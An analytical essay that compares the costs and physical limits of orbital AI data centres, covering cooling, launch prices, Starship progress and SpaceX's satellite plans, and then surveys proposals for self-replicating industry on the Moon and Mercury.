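Space is cold, but it has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite, like Earth itself, can lose heat only by radiating it. Forethought calculates how much heat one square metre of flat radiator can shed from its two sides:

heat shed = 2 × 0.92 × σ × T⁴ − heat absorbed from the sun and Earth

T is the temperature in kelvin, σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸), and 0.92 is how well the radiator's white paint emits heat compared with a perfect emitter. At 20 °C the panel emits 770 watts per square metre and absorbs 137, so it sheds 633. At 40 °C it sheds 866. A 1-gigawatt data centre therefore needs 1.2 to 1.6 square kilometres of radiators, much less than the area of its solar panels.

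Weight is the harder problem. The radiators on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts of heat per kilogram, and at that rate radiators for 1 gigawatt would weigh 77,000 tonnes. Forethought expects thin carbon-fibre panels to shed 175 to 360 watts per kilogram, which would cut the weight to between 3,000 and 6,000 tonnes. Cooling would then be 2% to 5% of the total cost, less than on Earth.

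Nishball and colleagues are more worried, calling cooling the largest structural constraint on computing in orbit. They note that the station's radiators could cool only half of one modern rack of AI servers. But the station is a poor guide, because its radiators use 1990s technology and run much colder than chips require. NASA's ground tests of newer carbon panels imply about 90 watts per kilogram, or 11,000 tonnes of radiator per gigawatt. That would make the satellites heavier than Forethought assumes, but it wouldn't rule them out. Nobody has yet flown such radiators at the necessary size.

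### Chips that nobody can replace

Technicians replace failed chips on Earth but not in orbit, where the panels and radiators that served those chips go to waste. Forethought assumes that 9% of chips fail each year, based on a large cluster run by Meta. At that rate, 62% (0.91⁵) still work after five years, so Forethought adds 38% to the cost of everything except the chips.

That allowance looks cautious, because most of the chips that fail do some work first. Averaged over the five years, about 80% of the chips are working, so 25% more hardware would be enough to do the same total work. Nishball and colleagues allow for 20% spares. The failure rate in orbit could be higher than on Earth, since radiation damages chips, or lower, since there is no dust or humidity. Google tested one of its AI chips at up to 20 times the radiation dose it would receive in five years and found no permanent faults.

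Slow links between satellites also limit which work can move to orbit. Training a leading model requires thousands of chips to exchange results at every step, and today's laser links carry at most about 100 gigabits a second, which is far too little. Answering users' requests is easier because a single satellite can handle each one. OpenAI used about half its compute for this in 2025. If the whole industry has a similar split and training has to stay on the ground, orbit can take at most half of AI's computing, enough for the total to double once without adding more on the ground.

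### What it would cost

Forethought compares the cost of a 1-gigawatt data centre over five years, the assumed life of a satellite. Servers and chips cost $25.6 billion in every case.

| Location and power | Launch cost per kg | Five-year cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, grid power | – | $37.6 billion |
| Earth, own solar and gas | – | $36.8 billion |
| Earth, own solar and batteries | – | $42.5 billion |
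| Orbit | $250 | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit | $100 | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit | $50 | $30.3 billion |

Computing in orbit becomes competitive when launch costs around $100 per kilogram, compared with about $1,500 when the study came out. At $50, orbit is 18% cheaper than the cheapest option on Earth. The saving is modest because most of the money goes on chips, which cost the same in both places. The two cheaper orbital cases also assume lighter servers.

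Launch costs depend mostly on how often SpaceX can reuse Starship, its largest rocket. A booster lifts the rocket off the ground, and an upper stage, called the Ship, continues to orbit. Forethought assumes that the pair costs $90 million to build. If each part flies ten times and each flight costs $5 million to operate, the cost is:

($90 million ÷ 10 + $5 million) ÷ 150,000 kilograms ≈ $93 per kilogram

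With 25 uses it falls to about $51. If SpaceX threw away the whole rocket every time, it would be about $475.

Forethought expects computing in orbit to match the cost of computing on Earth within three to five years if Starship's development stays on track. Nishball and colleagues, writing in June, expect this around 2040 in their main scenario. They estimate that an hour's use of an Nvidia B300 chip costs $8.64 in orbit and $2.37 on Earth, and that orbit is more than four times as expensive after allowing for failures and downtime.

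Launch costs probably explain much of the difference. Nishball and colleagues cite a future Starship price of about $250 per kilogram and expect computing in orbit to cost about 30% more than on Earth in the early 2030s. At that launch price, Forethought also finds that orbit costs 28% more than a site with grid power. The two analyses may therefore disagree more about how cheap Starship will become than about satellites. Nishball and colleagues also assume that investors will demand higher returns at first because the technology is new.

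Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, is more optimistic than either. Forethought quotes him as saying that "the lowest-cost place to put AI will be space" within two or three years. Nishball and colleagues model an "Elon Musk case", in which building data centres on Earth becomes much harder and chip production grows faster. Even in that case, costs in space come close to those on Earth only in the early 2030s.

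### How many flights a gigawatt takes

Forethought gives two scenarios for how quickly orbital computing could grow without transformative AI. In the slow one, SpaceX cannot reuse Starship rapidly until mid-2030. By 2031 it has 18 Starships, each flying every six days. They make 1,095 flights that year and carry about 4 gigawatts of computing.

In the fast scenario, Starship becomes rapidly reusable by 2027. By early 2028, four factories have built at least 48 Starships, each able to fly once a day. The fleet makes more than 10,000 flights that year, and computers drawing up to 100 gigawatts are running in orbit by the end of 2030.

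The slow scenario implies a weight for the satellites:

1,095 flights × 150 tonnes ÷ 4 gigawatts ≈ 41,000 tonnes per gigawatt

At that weight, 1 terawatt of orbital computing would be 41 million tonnes and take about 270,000 flights. Other figures give similar weights. Forethought's heavier radiators weigh 5,700 tonnes per gigawatt and make up about 13% of the mass, so the total would be 44,000 tonnes per gigawatt. Nishball and colleagues allow $1.6 million to launch a 30-kilowatt satellite. At the Falcon 9 prices they quote, that pays for about a tonne per satellite, which works out to 29,000 to 37,000 tonnes per gigawatt.

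Satellites could be much lighter. Solar arrays like those on SpaceX's Starlink communications satellites weigh 17,600 tonnes per gigawatt, and Forethought describes a stripped-down version that would weigh 8,400. Radiators that run at 40 °C weigh 2,800 tonnes, and the servers, frame and thrusters make up the remaining 18,000 tonnes or so. The table shows how much each change would reduce the number of flights, including halving the weight of the servers and frame, which is an illustrative assumption.

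| Design | Tonnes per gigawatt | Flights for 1 terawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Slow scenario | 41,000 | 270,000 |
| Lighter panels and radiators | 29,000 | 190,000 |
| The same, with servers and frame at half the weight | 20,000 | 130,000 |
| The same, with 200 tonnes per flight | 20,000 | 100,000 |

Lighter panels and radiators alone would need 75,000 flights at 150 tonnes each, even if the computers weighed nothing.

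The satellites also have to be replaced about every five years, which limits the size of the fleet:

largest fleet = flights per year × 5 years ÷ flights per gigawatt

At 41,000 tonnes per gigawatt, the slow scenario's 1,095 flights a year could keep at most 20 gigawatts in orbit, and 10,000 flights a year could keep about 180 gigawatts there. Keeping 1 terawatt in orbit would take 55,000 flights a year, or 150 a day. With the lightest design in the table, it would take 20,000 a year.

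### How close Starship is

Starship had flown 11 times by early 2026 without reaching orbit. It first reached orbit on 28 September, on its 14th flight, and released working Starlink satellites. *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight* (Boyle, 2026) reports that two engines shut down early and that the flight was shorter than planned.

The next flight lasted 22.5 hours and ended on 14 November, when the launch tower caught a returning Ship for the first time (Aviation Week, *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch*, 2026). SpaceX had already caught boosters on three flights. This time it sent the booster into the sea for safety reasons (Boyle, *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake*, 2026).

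Catching the Ship matters because a cost of $100 per kilogram depends on reusing it. SpaceX has not yet flown the same Ship twice. The heat shield has to withstand more than 1,400 °C on each return, and costly repairs between flights would cancel much of the saving.

The launch rate has to grow even more. Starship has made four flights since early 2026. To reach 1,095 launches a year in 2031, its launch rate would have to double about every seven months for five years, as fast as AI compute has grown since 2022. To reach 10,000 a year in 2028, it would have to double about every two months. The fast scenario's dates now look very unlikely, while the slow scenario's are demanding but plausible.

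### SpaceX's million satellites

On 30 January 2026, SpaceX applied to the US communications regulator, the FCC, to launch up to a million data-centre satellites (FCC, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). The FCC approved the plan, called Starmind, on 25 November. The satellites would measure 70 to 75 metres and orbit at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometres (Szondy, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, 2026). Nvidia announced a computing platform for them on 1 December, and other AI satellites might also use it (Wall, *The heart of Starmind*, 2026).

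Heffernan (2026) estimates in *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* that the full fleet of one million satellites would have a capacity of 175 gigawatts, or 175 kilowatts per satellite. That is about six times what all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would draw at full load. If AI's power needs keep doubling every year, the fleet would cover less than three years of growth after 2025.

Low orbit may not have room for many more satellites. Nishball and colleagues cite estimates that it can hold from 100,000 to more than a million, and the dawn-dusk orbits are only a small part of it. Larger satellites could carry more computing in the same number of slots.

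Musk predicted in February 2026 that within about five years SpaceX would launch a few hundred gigawatts of AI computing a year. The company's May filing for its stock-market listing sets a goal of 100 gigawatts a year but no date. At 41,000 tonnes per gigawatt, that would take 27,000 flights a year. SpaceX says the goal "will require thousands of launches per year", so it must be counting on satellites that weigh at most half as much per gigawatt, even if each flight carries 200 tonnes.

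Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, doubts that the project will get beyond a pilot fleet. He compares the thousands of launches SpaceX needs with the roughly 145 a year that US authorities have cleared, which is enough for about half a gigawatt. He also reviewed four independent cost models, in which computing in orbit costs from about one and a half to more than three times as much as on the ground. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed SpaceX's application, but the gap he describes appears in SpaceX's own figures. Getting permission for more launches may be easier than carrying them out. SpaceX made four Starship flights this year, far fewer than it was cleared to make, so the cap is not limiting it for now.

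### Other projects

Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025. It would fly satellites with Google's own AI chips in clusters, a kilometre or less from one another, so that their laser links could carry 1 to 2 trillion bits a second. If they can hold that formation, some training might also move to orbit.

The start-up Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite with one Nvidia H100 in 2025. It has applied to operate 88,000 orbital data centres, according to the American Astronomical Society (2026). It eventually wants to dock 40-megawatt modules to a large station, where cables could replace laser links. Forethought considers Starcloud's published costs too optimistic.

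Blue Origin plans a fleet of separate satellites too. Its New Glenn rocket carries 45 tonnes, less than a third of Starship's load, and the company has shelved work on reusing the upper stage. Canales reports that by November 2026, New Glenn's next launch for Amazon's satellite network had slipped to January. In China, the Three-Body Computing Constellation had 12 working satellites by May 2026 and had run Alibaba's Qwen3 language model on them. China's closest match for Starship, the Long March 9, may not fly until sometime between 2030 and 2033.

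These projects show that AI chips work in orbit, but none comes near a gigawatt. Large-scale orbital computing in the next several years will almost certainly depend on Starship.

### What leaves Earth, and what stays

An orbital data centre moves its electricity use off Earth, but factories on Earth must still make its chips and panels, and rockets must burn fuel to lift them. The table gives rough shares for satellites that weigh 41,000 tonnes per gigawatt. The energy, land and heat figures are illustrative calculations.

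| Demand on Earth | Share that launching removes |
|---|---|
| Electricity to run the chips | All |
| Total energy, if the fleet stays the same size | About 85% |
| Total energy, if the fleet doubles every year | About half |
| Land for power supply | About the same share as total energy |
| Cooling water | Nearly all |
| Waste heat, from low orbit | Little or none |
| Waste heat, from high orbit | Most |
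| Chip factories | None |
| Metals | None |

Rocket fuel accounts for most of the energy still used on Earth. Starship burns about 1,000 tonnes of methane per flight, containing about 50 trillion joules, and the rest of its 4,500 tonnes of propellant is oxygen. At 274 flights per gigawatt, the fuel holds as much energy as the satellites' chips use in five months. If a satellite takes as much energy to make as the same weight of aluminium, about 200 million joules per kilogram, manufacturing adds another three months. Together, fuel and manufacturing take as much energy as the chips use in eight months, or about 14% of what they use over a five-year life.

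Fast growth makes this worse, because building and launching satellites uses energy on Earth before they start work. If the fleet doubles every year, companies must launch about 0.7 gigawatts a year for each gigawatt in orbit. Fuel and manufacturing then use about half a watt on Earth for every watt the fleet uses. Satellites half as heavy would cut this to a quarter of a watt.

Forethought estimates that 100 gigawatts of solar-powered data centres on Earth would take up 5,000 to 10,000 square kilometres, mostly for panels. Putting the data centres in orbit would avoid most of that land use, although producing the energy for fuel and manufacturing would still take some land if it came from solar power.

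Computers in low orbit still heat Earth. By Forethought's figures, Earth fills about a quarter of a radiator's view from that height, so about a quarter of the heat a satellite gives off lands on Earth. Most of this heat comes from the solar panels rather than the chips. The panels are only partly efficient and lose output as they age, so they have to catch about 10 watts of sunlight for each watt the chips use, and nearly all of that light would otherwise have missed Earth. This adds 2 to 2.5 watts of heat to Earth for each watt of computing, compared with 1.25 for solar panels in a desert and 3 for a nuclear plant.

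At 1 terawatt this would warm the planet by less than a hundredth of a degree, but it means that satellites in low orbit are still subject to the Earth ceiling. To avoid it, they would have to be much farther away. At 36,000 kilometres, the height of many television satellites, Earth fills less than 1% of a satellite's view. Satellites there would take more fuel to launch and would have to cross belts of strong radiation on the way. Nishball and colleagues reject a site 1.5 million kilometres towards the sun because a signal takes ten seconds to get there and back. That delay would be too long for a conversation, but an AI worker that spends hours on a research problem could tolerate it.

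Launching computers from Earth relieves the demand for chips least, and chips are also in the shortest supply at present. Nishball and colleagues find that companies outside China could have up to 338 gigawatts of data-centre capacity on Earth by 2030, and can add capacity faster than the industry can make chips to fill it. They estimate that each gigawatt of AI computing takes 354,000 silicon wafers, counting processors, memory and packaging. Musk's planned Terafab chip factory is meant to reach a million wafers a month, roughly 70% of the present output of TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips. By that estimate, Terafab could supply chips for only about 34 gigawatts a year, so SpaceX's goal of 100 gigawatts a year would need three factories of that size.

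Computers in orbit would lose more metal than computers on the ground. People can recover copper and aluminium from a scrapped server on Earth, but a satellite in low orbit normally burns up at the end of its life. A 100-gigawatt fleet would lose about 800,000 tonnes of material a year that way. Forethought estimates that this would put 30 to 70 times as much aluminium oxide into the upper atmosphere as today's plans for large satellite networks, and it cites research suggesting that the extra oxide could damage the ozone layer. Boosting old satellites into higher orbits would avoid the pollution, but it would take more fuel, leave more debris in orbit and still lose the metal.

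Fuel eventually limits launches too. Keeping 1 terawatt in orbit would use a manageable 2% or so of the natural gas the world now produces. But Nishball and colleagues report that SpaceX has promised Musk up to 302 million shares if the company delivers 100 terawatts of off-Earth data centres a year. If those data centres weigh 41,000 tonnes per gigawatt, launching them would take about 50 Starship flights a minute and burn roughly nine times the world's present gas output. Growth on that scale would need satellites built mostly from material already in space.

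## How long would self-replicating industry in space take to grow?

A factory on the Moon could build satellites from lunar rock and launch them with far less energy than a rocket needs to leave Earth. Engineers have been designing such factories since at least 1980, but nobody has built one. Before one could take over much of AI's growth, engineers would have to develop a seed, the equipment that starts the industry, and land it. The seed would then have to get close to closure, so that it makes nearly all its own parts, and after that double many times.

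The number of doublings needed depends on the goal. One goal might be to build 1 terawatt of new AI satellites a year, which is about 30 times the power of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. At 41,000 tonnes per gigawatt, factories would have to make 41 million tonnes of satellites a year. A 100-tonne factory that makes its own weight in goods each year would first have to grow 410,000-fold, which is about 19 doublings. That would take about 19 years if it doubled every year, or 19 months if it doubled every month.

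### Why a factory can't easily copy itself

The table shows what closure involves by listing the parts of a robot that digs lunar soil. Its entries mostly follow *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016) by Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Canada.

| Part | Could a lunar factory make it? |
|---|---|
| Frame and bucket | Yes, from iron or aluminium |
| Motor core | Yes, from iron with a little silicon |
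| Wire | Yes, though some alloys need nickel and cobalt, which are scarce on the Moon |
| Insulation and lubricant | Yes, but they use scarce carbon, and making them takes chlorine |
| Ball bearings | With difficulty, because they need very precise grinding |
| Solar cells | Poor ones, which turn 1% to 5% of sunlight into electricity |
| Computer chips | Not with any equipment light enough to send at the start |

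Every part needs a machine to make it, and that machine has parts of its own, so the list of parts a self-replicating factory must make can keep growing. According to Freitas and Zachary (1981), the list ends only if each part adds, on average, less than one new part. If a factory begins with 1,000 kinds of part and each adds half a new one, the total is 1,000 + 500 + 250 and so on, or 2,000. If each part adds nine-tenths of a new one, the total is 10,000, and if each adds a whole one, the list never ends. Industry on Earth makes all its own machines, so a finite list exists, but nobody knows how short it can be.

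Scarce elements cause a different problem, because the factory has to dig up enough soil to get them. For each element, the soil needed per kilogram of product is:

soil needed = element's share of the product ÷ (its share of the soil × fraction recovered)

The element that requires the most soil determines how much a factory must dig, since the same soil can yield all the others. For example, an element that makes up 1% of the product and 0.01% of the soil requires about 108 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product if 93% of it is recovered. Freitas and Zachary applied this calculation to three lists of materials. In one, a lunar factory designed around 18 elements would need 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. In another, a factory that used the 84 elements of American industry would need nearly 3,000.

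The first 90% of the material is much easier to supply. For all three lists, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil supplied more than 90% of the material by weight. Freitas and Zachary therefore thought it might be cheaper to import the last 5% to 10% from Earth. Engineers call these imports "vitamins" because they are essential in small amounts.

Imports limit growth once the factory is large. If rockets can land 100,000 tonnes of parts a year, a factory that imports 5% of its output by weight can make at most 2 million tonnes a year. At 0.5%, it can make up to 20 million. The factory can keep doubling until it needs all the available rocket capacity, and after that it can grow no faster than that capacity does.

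Chips are the exception because they are light. If a processor with its memory weighs 100 grams and draws a kilowatt, the chips for a gigawatt weigh only 100 tonnes, against 41,000 tonnes for the whole satellites. A lunar factory that imported every AI chip could still avoid launching more than 99% of the weight from Earth, though all the chip-making would remain there.

### NASA's 100-ton factory

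In the summer of 1980, NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education ran a ten-week study on using machine intelligence in space. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) reports the results, including a plan for a lunar factory that would grow from a 100-ton seed. Freitas and Zachary chose that weight partly because about four Apollo missions could have landed it, and partly because some chemical equipment would not work well at a smaller size.

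Robots would spend the first year melting soil into basalt slabs with focused sunlight and setting up the factory on top of them. The factory would be a disc 120 metres across under a canopy of solar cells, with a nominal power of 1.7 megawatts. Mining robots would dig a ring-shaped pit around it and fill the inner edge with waste so that the disc could spread outward. Mined material would go in half-ton loads to chemical plants, then to machines that cast and cut parts, and finally to assembly robots.

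The study assumed that the seed could make 100 tons of its own components a year. It estimated that output would reach about a million tons a year after ten years and more than 4 billion after 18, roughly as much as all human industry produced at the time of the study. These figures assume that every new machine starts helping the others immediately, so that output doubles about every eight months. If each factory builds only a copy of itself, doubling takes 12 months, and output after 18 years, including the year of setting up, is 13 million tons a year, almost 300-fold lower.

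By the same arithmetic, the factory would be big enough to make a terawatt of satellites a year about 20 years after landing if each unit worked alone, or 13 to 14 years if the units cooperated perfectly. The real figure would probably be closer to 20 years, because machines are harder to share across a factory covering thousands of square kilometres than across one 120 metres wide.

Growth could also slow because of geometry. If only the factories at the edge of the disc have room to build, the number of new factories depends on the length of the edge, not the area inside it, so growth is no longer exponential. Freitas and Zachary answer that roads could carry material out from the middle. That seems right, but part of each doubling then goes to transport, and that share rises as the disc spreads.

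The one-year replication time has little support. Freitas and Zachary call it a "trial" value and describe their numbers for the components as crude. They showed that it was consistent with their rough estimates of weight and power needs, but not that a working factory would achieve it.

### Starting with worse machines

A NASA team proposed a cheaper way to begin, with equipment that cannot copy itself (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016, *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*). The first set weighs 7.7 tonnes and needs 64 kilowatts. It contains five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots that people operate from Earth, and 2 tonnes of power equipment.

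This set makes a second one from crude lunar alloys, and because the metal is poor, the new machines weigh two and a half times as much. Later generations refine better metals and add plastics. Earth supplies complete electronic units at first, but lunar industry makes 90% of its electronics by weight by the third generation and 99%, including computer chips, by the fifth. By the sixth, it makes everything.

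Metzger and colleagues estimate that the whole process takes about 20 years. The cheapest version lands 12 tonnes of equipment from Earth on the Moon and ends with 156 tonnes of machines and 60 robots. A faster version lands 41 tonnes and ends with as much as 40,000 tonnes of machines and up to 100,000 robots. After that, they expect the industry to triple each year, which means doubling about every seven and a half months. At that rate, reaching factories that could make a terawatt of satellites a year would take another six years from 40,000 tonnes, or 11 years from 156 tonnes.

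The model is a spreadsheet, and its results are sensitive to a few inputs, especially the printers' hourly output relative to the weight of the equipment. Metzger and colleagues assume each printer makes half a kilogram an hour, but commercial printers at the time made only 0.10 to 0.15. At that speed, a generation could take up to ten years instead of two. The team suggests printing moulds and casting most parts, as factories on Earth do to make many identical parts quickly.

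Sunlight matters almost as much. Some peaks near the lunar poles are lit most of the time, and the model assumes that machines there can work 70% of the time. Nearer the equator, where night lasts two weeks, they would work about 40% of the time, and the industry would end up less than a tenth as large. With slow robots, planners would have to either land more weight from Earth (83 tonnes in total) or wait longer.

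The least convincing step is making the chips. Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, are hard to build even on Earth, and thousands of specialised suppliers contribute to each one. A chip factory also needs very pure chemicals and gases. Metzger and colleagues nevertheless expect robots to build lithography machines "as easily as human workers build them on Earth". Their plan sets aside 80 tonnes of construction equipment to build dust-free laboratories, which does not look like nearly enough for that supply chain. The plan's early, crude chips might run a digger, but not an AI worker.

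### Machines without microchips

Ellery avoids the problem by leaving chips out. He points out that a modern chip plant costs around $10 billion and uses about 30 complicated processes, which he considers "totally infeasible" for a self-copying factory. His machines would instead use vacuum tubes, which early computers used, because a factory can make them from a few metals and glass or ceramic. His group steered a small robot around obstacles without a general-purpose computer, using a circuit that imitates two nerve cells.

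The rest of the design also relies on simple parts. Mirrors or lenses concentrate sunlight to melt rock, and heated metal surfaces turn some of that heat into electricity on the same principle as vacuum tubes. Flywheels store this energy through the lunar night. Motors use coils instead of permanent magnets because lunar soil has too little of the rare-earth metals that strong magnets need. Nickel and cobalt have to come from the remains of metal asteroids that hit the Moon. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) likewise finds that a lunar factory can reach full closure of materials only with asteroid metal.

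Sodium and chlorine would still come from Earth as salt, which the factory would recycle. Ellery treats this dependence as a safety feature, because people could stop the machines from multiplying by withholding the salt.

*Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (Ellery, 2024) outlines a later version that lands 10 tonnes and lets the seed grow to 100 tonnes before it starts making copies. That cuts the weight to launch by 90% but adds 3.3 doublings, or more than three years if each doubling takes a year. The lighter launch isn't worth that delay when AI's power needs double in the meantime.

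| Design | Landed from Earth | Time to copy or advance | Energy | Imports | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's 1980 study | 100 tons | 1 year, after 1 year of setting up | Solar cells | None, or 5% to 10% if cheaper | Over 4 billion tons a year after 18 years |
| Metzger and colleagues | 12 to 41 tonnes | About 2 years per generation | Solar cells | Electronics, falling to none | 156 to 40,000 tonnes of machines |
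| Ellery | 10 tonnes, growing to 100 | Counted in generations | Focused sunlight | Sodium and chlorine | 1.6 million copies in 13 generations |

Ellery's last figure assumes that every machine makes two more in each generation. It doesn't include a replication time, so it can't be used to estimate when the copies would exist.

A factory that always relied on imports could start sooner. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) describes one that makes its simple parts, imports its most complicated machinery from Earth and, if it is on the Moon, takes instructions from computers on Earth. Anyone in a hurry would probably choose this approach, because it doesn't require the hardest inventions and its need for imports would not limit growth until the factory was already large.

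### The same idea in a desert

In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed that self-copying machines could multiply in a desert. The machines, which they called auxons and which nobody has built, would run on sunlight, extract metals and silicon from ordinary dirt at high temperature, and spread until they covered enough ground to supply energy on a global scale.

Engineers could test closure cheaply in a desert. They could fence off a factory, let it copy itself and weigh everything that trucks brought in. They could also repair it quickly. A factory that failed there would have little chance on the Moon, where it would have no air, no water except some polar ice and nobody on site to repair it.

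The lack of auxons is only weak evidence that closure is impossible, because a factory on Earth has no reason to make its own bearings when it can buy them. Companies have pursued automation instead. Freitas and Zachary describe a Japanese plant, planned for late 1980, in which robots supervised by 100 people would build other robots. Such a plant could run with almost no people and still depend on outside suppliers for its steel, chips and bearings. Replacing factory workers on Earth with robots will therefore not necessarily produce a seed for the Moon.

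### Taking Mercury apart

In the most ambitious proposal, machines turn the planet Mercury into a swarm of solar collectors around the sun. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates how quickly they could do this. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to know how much energy a civilisation would need to send probes to other galaxies, but their calculation also gives an estimate of how fast industry in space could grow.

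Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario starts with 1 square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power mines and an electromagnetic launcher, which throws material into space. Factories take five years to turn half of this material into thin mirrors and other collectors, which beam power back to Mercury to launch material for more collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight the collectors catch arrives as useful power and that a tenth of this power lifts material. In this scenario, Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years.

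The five years are a delay, and some discussions mistake them for a doubling time. Each square metre of collector weighs about 4 kilograms, so the launcher has to lift 8. Lifting a kilogram takes 9 million joules, or 90 million once the other uses of power are included. The collector delivers about 3,000 watts, which gives an energy payback time of:

8 kilograms × 90 million joules ÷ 3,000 watts ≈ 240,000 seconds, or a little under three days

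Because the payback is so short, each five-year round multiplies the power by more than 100, and the long-run doubling time is about eight months. If the power doubled only once every five years, the job would take more than 250 years.

If faster factories cut the delay from five years to six months, the total would fall to about six years, by rough arithmetic on the same assumptions. A mining colony of a million tonnes that doubled every month would need about 48 doublings, or four years, to match Mercury's mass. Armstrong said in a talk that the real figure would be 15 years or less, and that the builders would probably use large asteroids. On Earth, though, Binder's best solar design would allow a doubling time of about a month at the slowest.

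Heat is the most serious physical objection to the full plan. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, thequantummilkman calculates that if all the sun's power reached Mercury and turned into heat, the surface would have to be at 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. Nothing stays solid at even a twentieth of that temperature. The machines would therefore have to limit their power, and the lower the limit, the longer the job takes. The table follows the post's assumption that half the power lifts material and half becomes heat.

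| Highest surface temperature | What sets the limit | Time to lift the whole planet |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 kelvin | The most heat-resistant solids known melt | About 50 years |
| 3,000 kelvin | Iron and rock boil | About 170 years |
| 2,000 kelvin | Iron and rock melt | About 850 years |
| 1,000 kelvin | Some machinery might still work | About 14,000 years |

If only a tenth of the power went into lifting material and the rest became heat on the planet, these times would increase ninefold. The figure of 31 years for the whole planet therefore looks wrong unless the builders found another way to shed the heat. Asteroids would shed heat more easily, because many small bodies have more surface area for their mass than one large one. But the whole asteroid belt has less than 1% of Mercury's mass, and sunlight there is about a fiftieth as strong as at Mercury.

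This objection hardly matters for relieving Earth. A petawatt of collectors would weigh about 1.3 billion tonnes, a few trillionths of Mercury's mass. Even if the surface were kept no hotter than 1,000 kelvin and nine-tenths of the power were wasted, Mercury could shed heat fast enough for launchers to lift that much material in about a minute. Surface panels alone could supply tens of petawatts long before the swarm became large, because Mercury receives about 170 petawatts of sunlight, nearly as much as Earth.

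The most important objection is that Armstrong and Sandberg assume machines can do any task that people can, including building new factories. They expect such technology to become available "over the next few millennia". Their estimate also starts when the first panels, mines and launcher are already working on Mercury. NASA's MESSENGER probe took six and a half years to get into orbit around the planet, so if the initial equipment broke down, a spare part could take years to arrive. Their result is good evidence that the doubling stage could be short, but it provides almost no evidence about the two stages before it.

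### What engineers have made so far

The evidence for those earlier stages comes almost entirely from Earth. Metzger and colleagues report that NASA and its partners have field-tested robotic excavators and pavers, and that in 2008 and 2010 they ran equipment for making oxygen from soil on Mauna Kea, a volcano in Hawaii. Between 2021 and 2023, a device on NASA's Perseverance rover made about 120 grams of oxygen on Mars, but it used Martian air, and the Moon has no air.

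Metal production has been demonstrated only in laboratories. Ellery's group extracted alumina from simulated lunar highland rock and turned it into high-purity aluminium. The method passes a current through molten salt, so it also relies on recycled chlorine. The group has also 3D-printed electric motors, which Ellery considers a major step because diggers, pumps, lathes and the printers all need them. Blue Origin announced in 2023 that it had made working solar cells from simulated lunar soil.

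These are the right pieces, but nobody has joined them into a chain that turns lunar soil into a working machine. Nobody has yet made metal or a solar cell on the Moon. NASA had planned a mission, Resource Prospector, to extract water and oxygen there around 2020, but cancelled it in 2018. The NASA factory would have to process about 4,500 tonnes of soil to make its first copy, while the Apollo astronauts brought home 382 kilograms from six landings.

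Freitas and Zachary thought in 1981 that a dedicated research effort of about two decades could produce the necessary technology. Forty-five years later, no seed exists, but no government or company has paid for such an effort. The lack of a seed therefore shows that nobody found the work worth the money, more than it shows how hard the work is. Metzger and colleagues argue that much of the research happened anyway, in robotics and 3D printing for use on Earth.

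### Musk's lunar satellite factories

SpaceX now says it wants to pay for industry on the Moon. *'Pure insanity'* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Elon Musk described the plan to investors in August 2026, on the company's first earnings call since its stock-market listing. Starships would carry equipment to the Moon, where robots would assemble factories. The factories would extract aluminium, titanium and silicon from the soil and build AI satellites, using chips and some other materials from Earth. An electromagnetic launcher, or mass driver, would then launch the satellites into space without rockets.

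SpaceQ reports that factories on the Moon would make the solar arrays and radiators, which are the heavy parts, while chips would come from Earth at first. This division makes sense because leaving the Moon takes about a twentieth of the energy that leaving Earth does, and the Moon has no air to slow the satellites down. By rough arithmetic, launching a terawatt of satellites a year would take about 4 gigawatts with a perfectly efficient launcher. Making them would take around 260 gigawatts if they need as much energy to make as the same weight of aluminium.

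In a memo quoted by Universe Today, Musk wrote that lunar factories could put 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites a year into deep space. At 41,000 tonnes per gigawatt, even 500 terawatts of satellites would weigh 20 billion tonnes, around ten times the world's yearly steel output. The chips alone would weigh about 50 million tonnes, five times the most Musk says Starship will ever lift in a year. Making that many each year would take about 15,000 factories the size of his planned Terafab. The plan works with imported chips at a few terawatts a year, but reaching 500 would require making advanced chips on the Moon, and nobody has a credible design for doing that.

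Musk's timelines are either vague or very short. Quartz reports his claim that SpaceX could have a "self-growing city on the Moon" in less than ten years, and Scientific American reports that in August he told investors it would all happen "faster than you think". A former SpaceX engineer told Gerut that Musk is usually "off by a few years and a little on the optimistic side". He may be off by more than that here, because so many of the project's steps are untested.

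The people Gerut interviewed were mostly former colleagues or suppliers with an interest in lunar business, yet they described serious difficulties. Lunar dust is sharp and electrically charged, and it sticks to solar panels. One side of a machine can be far below freezing while the other is hotter than boiling water. One of them thought the two-week night would make nuclear power necessary. SpaceX is also more cautious in its legal documents. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) describes a filing that gives this warning and applies it to the company's plans for the Moon as well. Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to avoid lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what SpaceX's engineers expect.

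### How much time AI engineers could save

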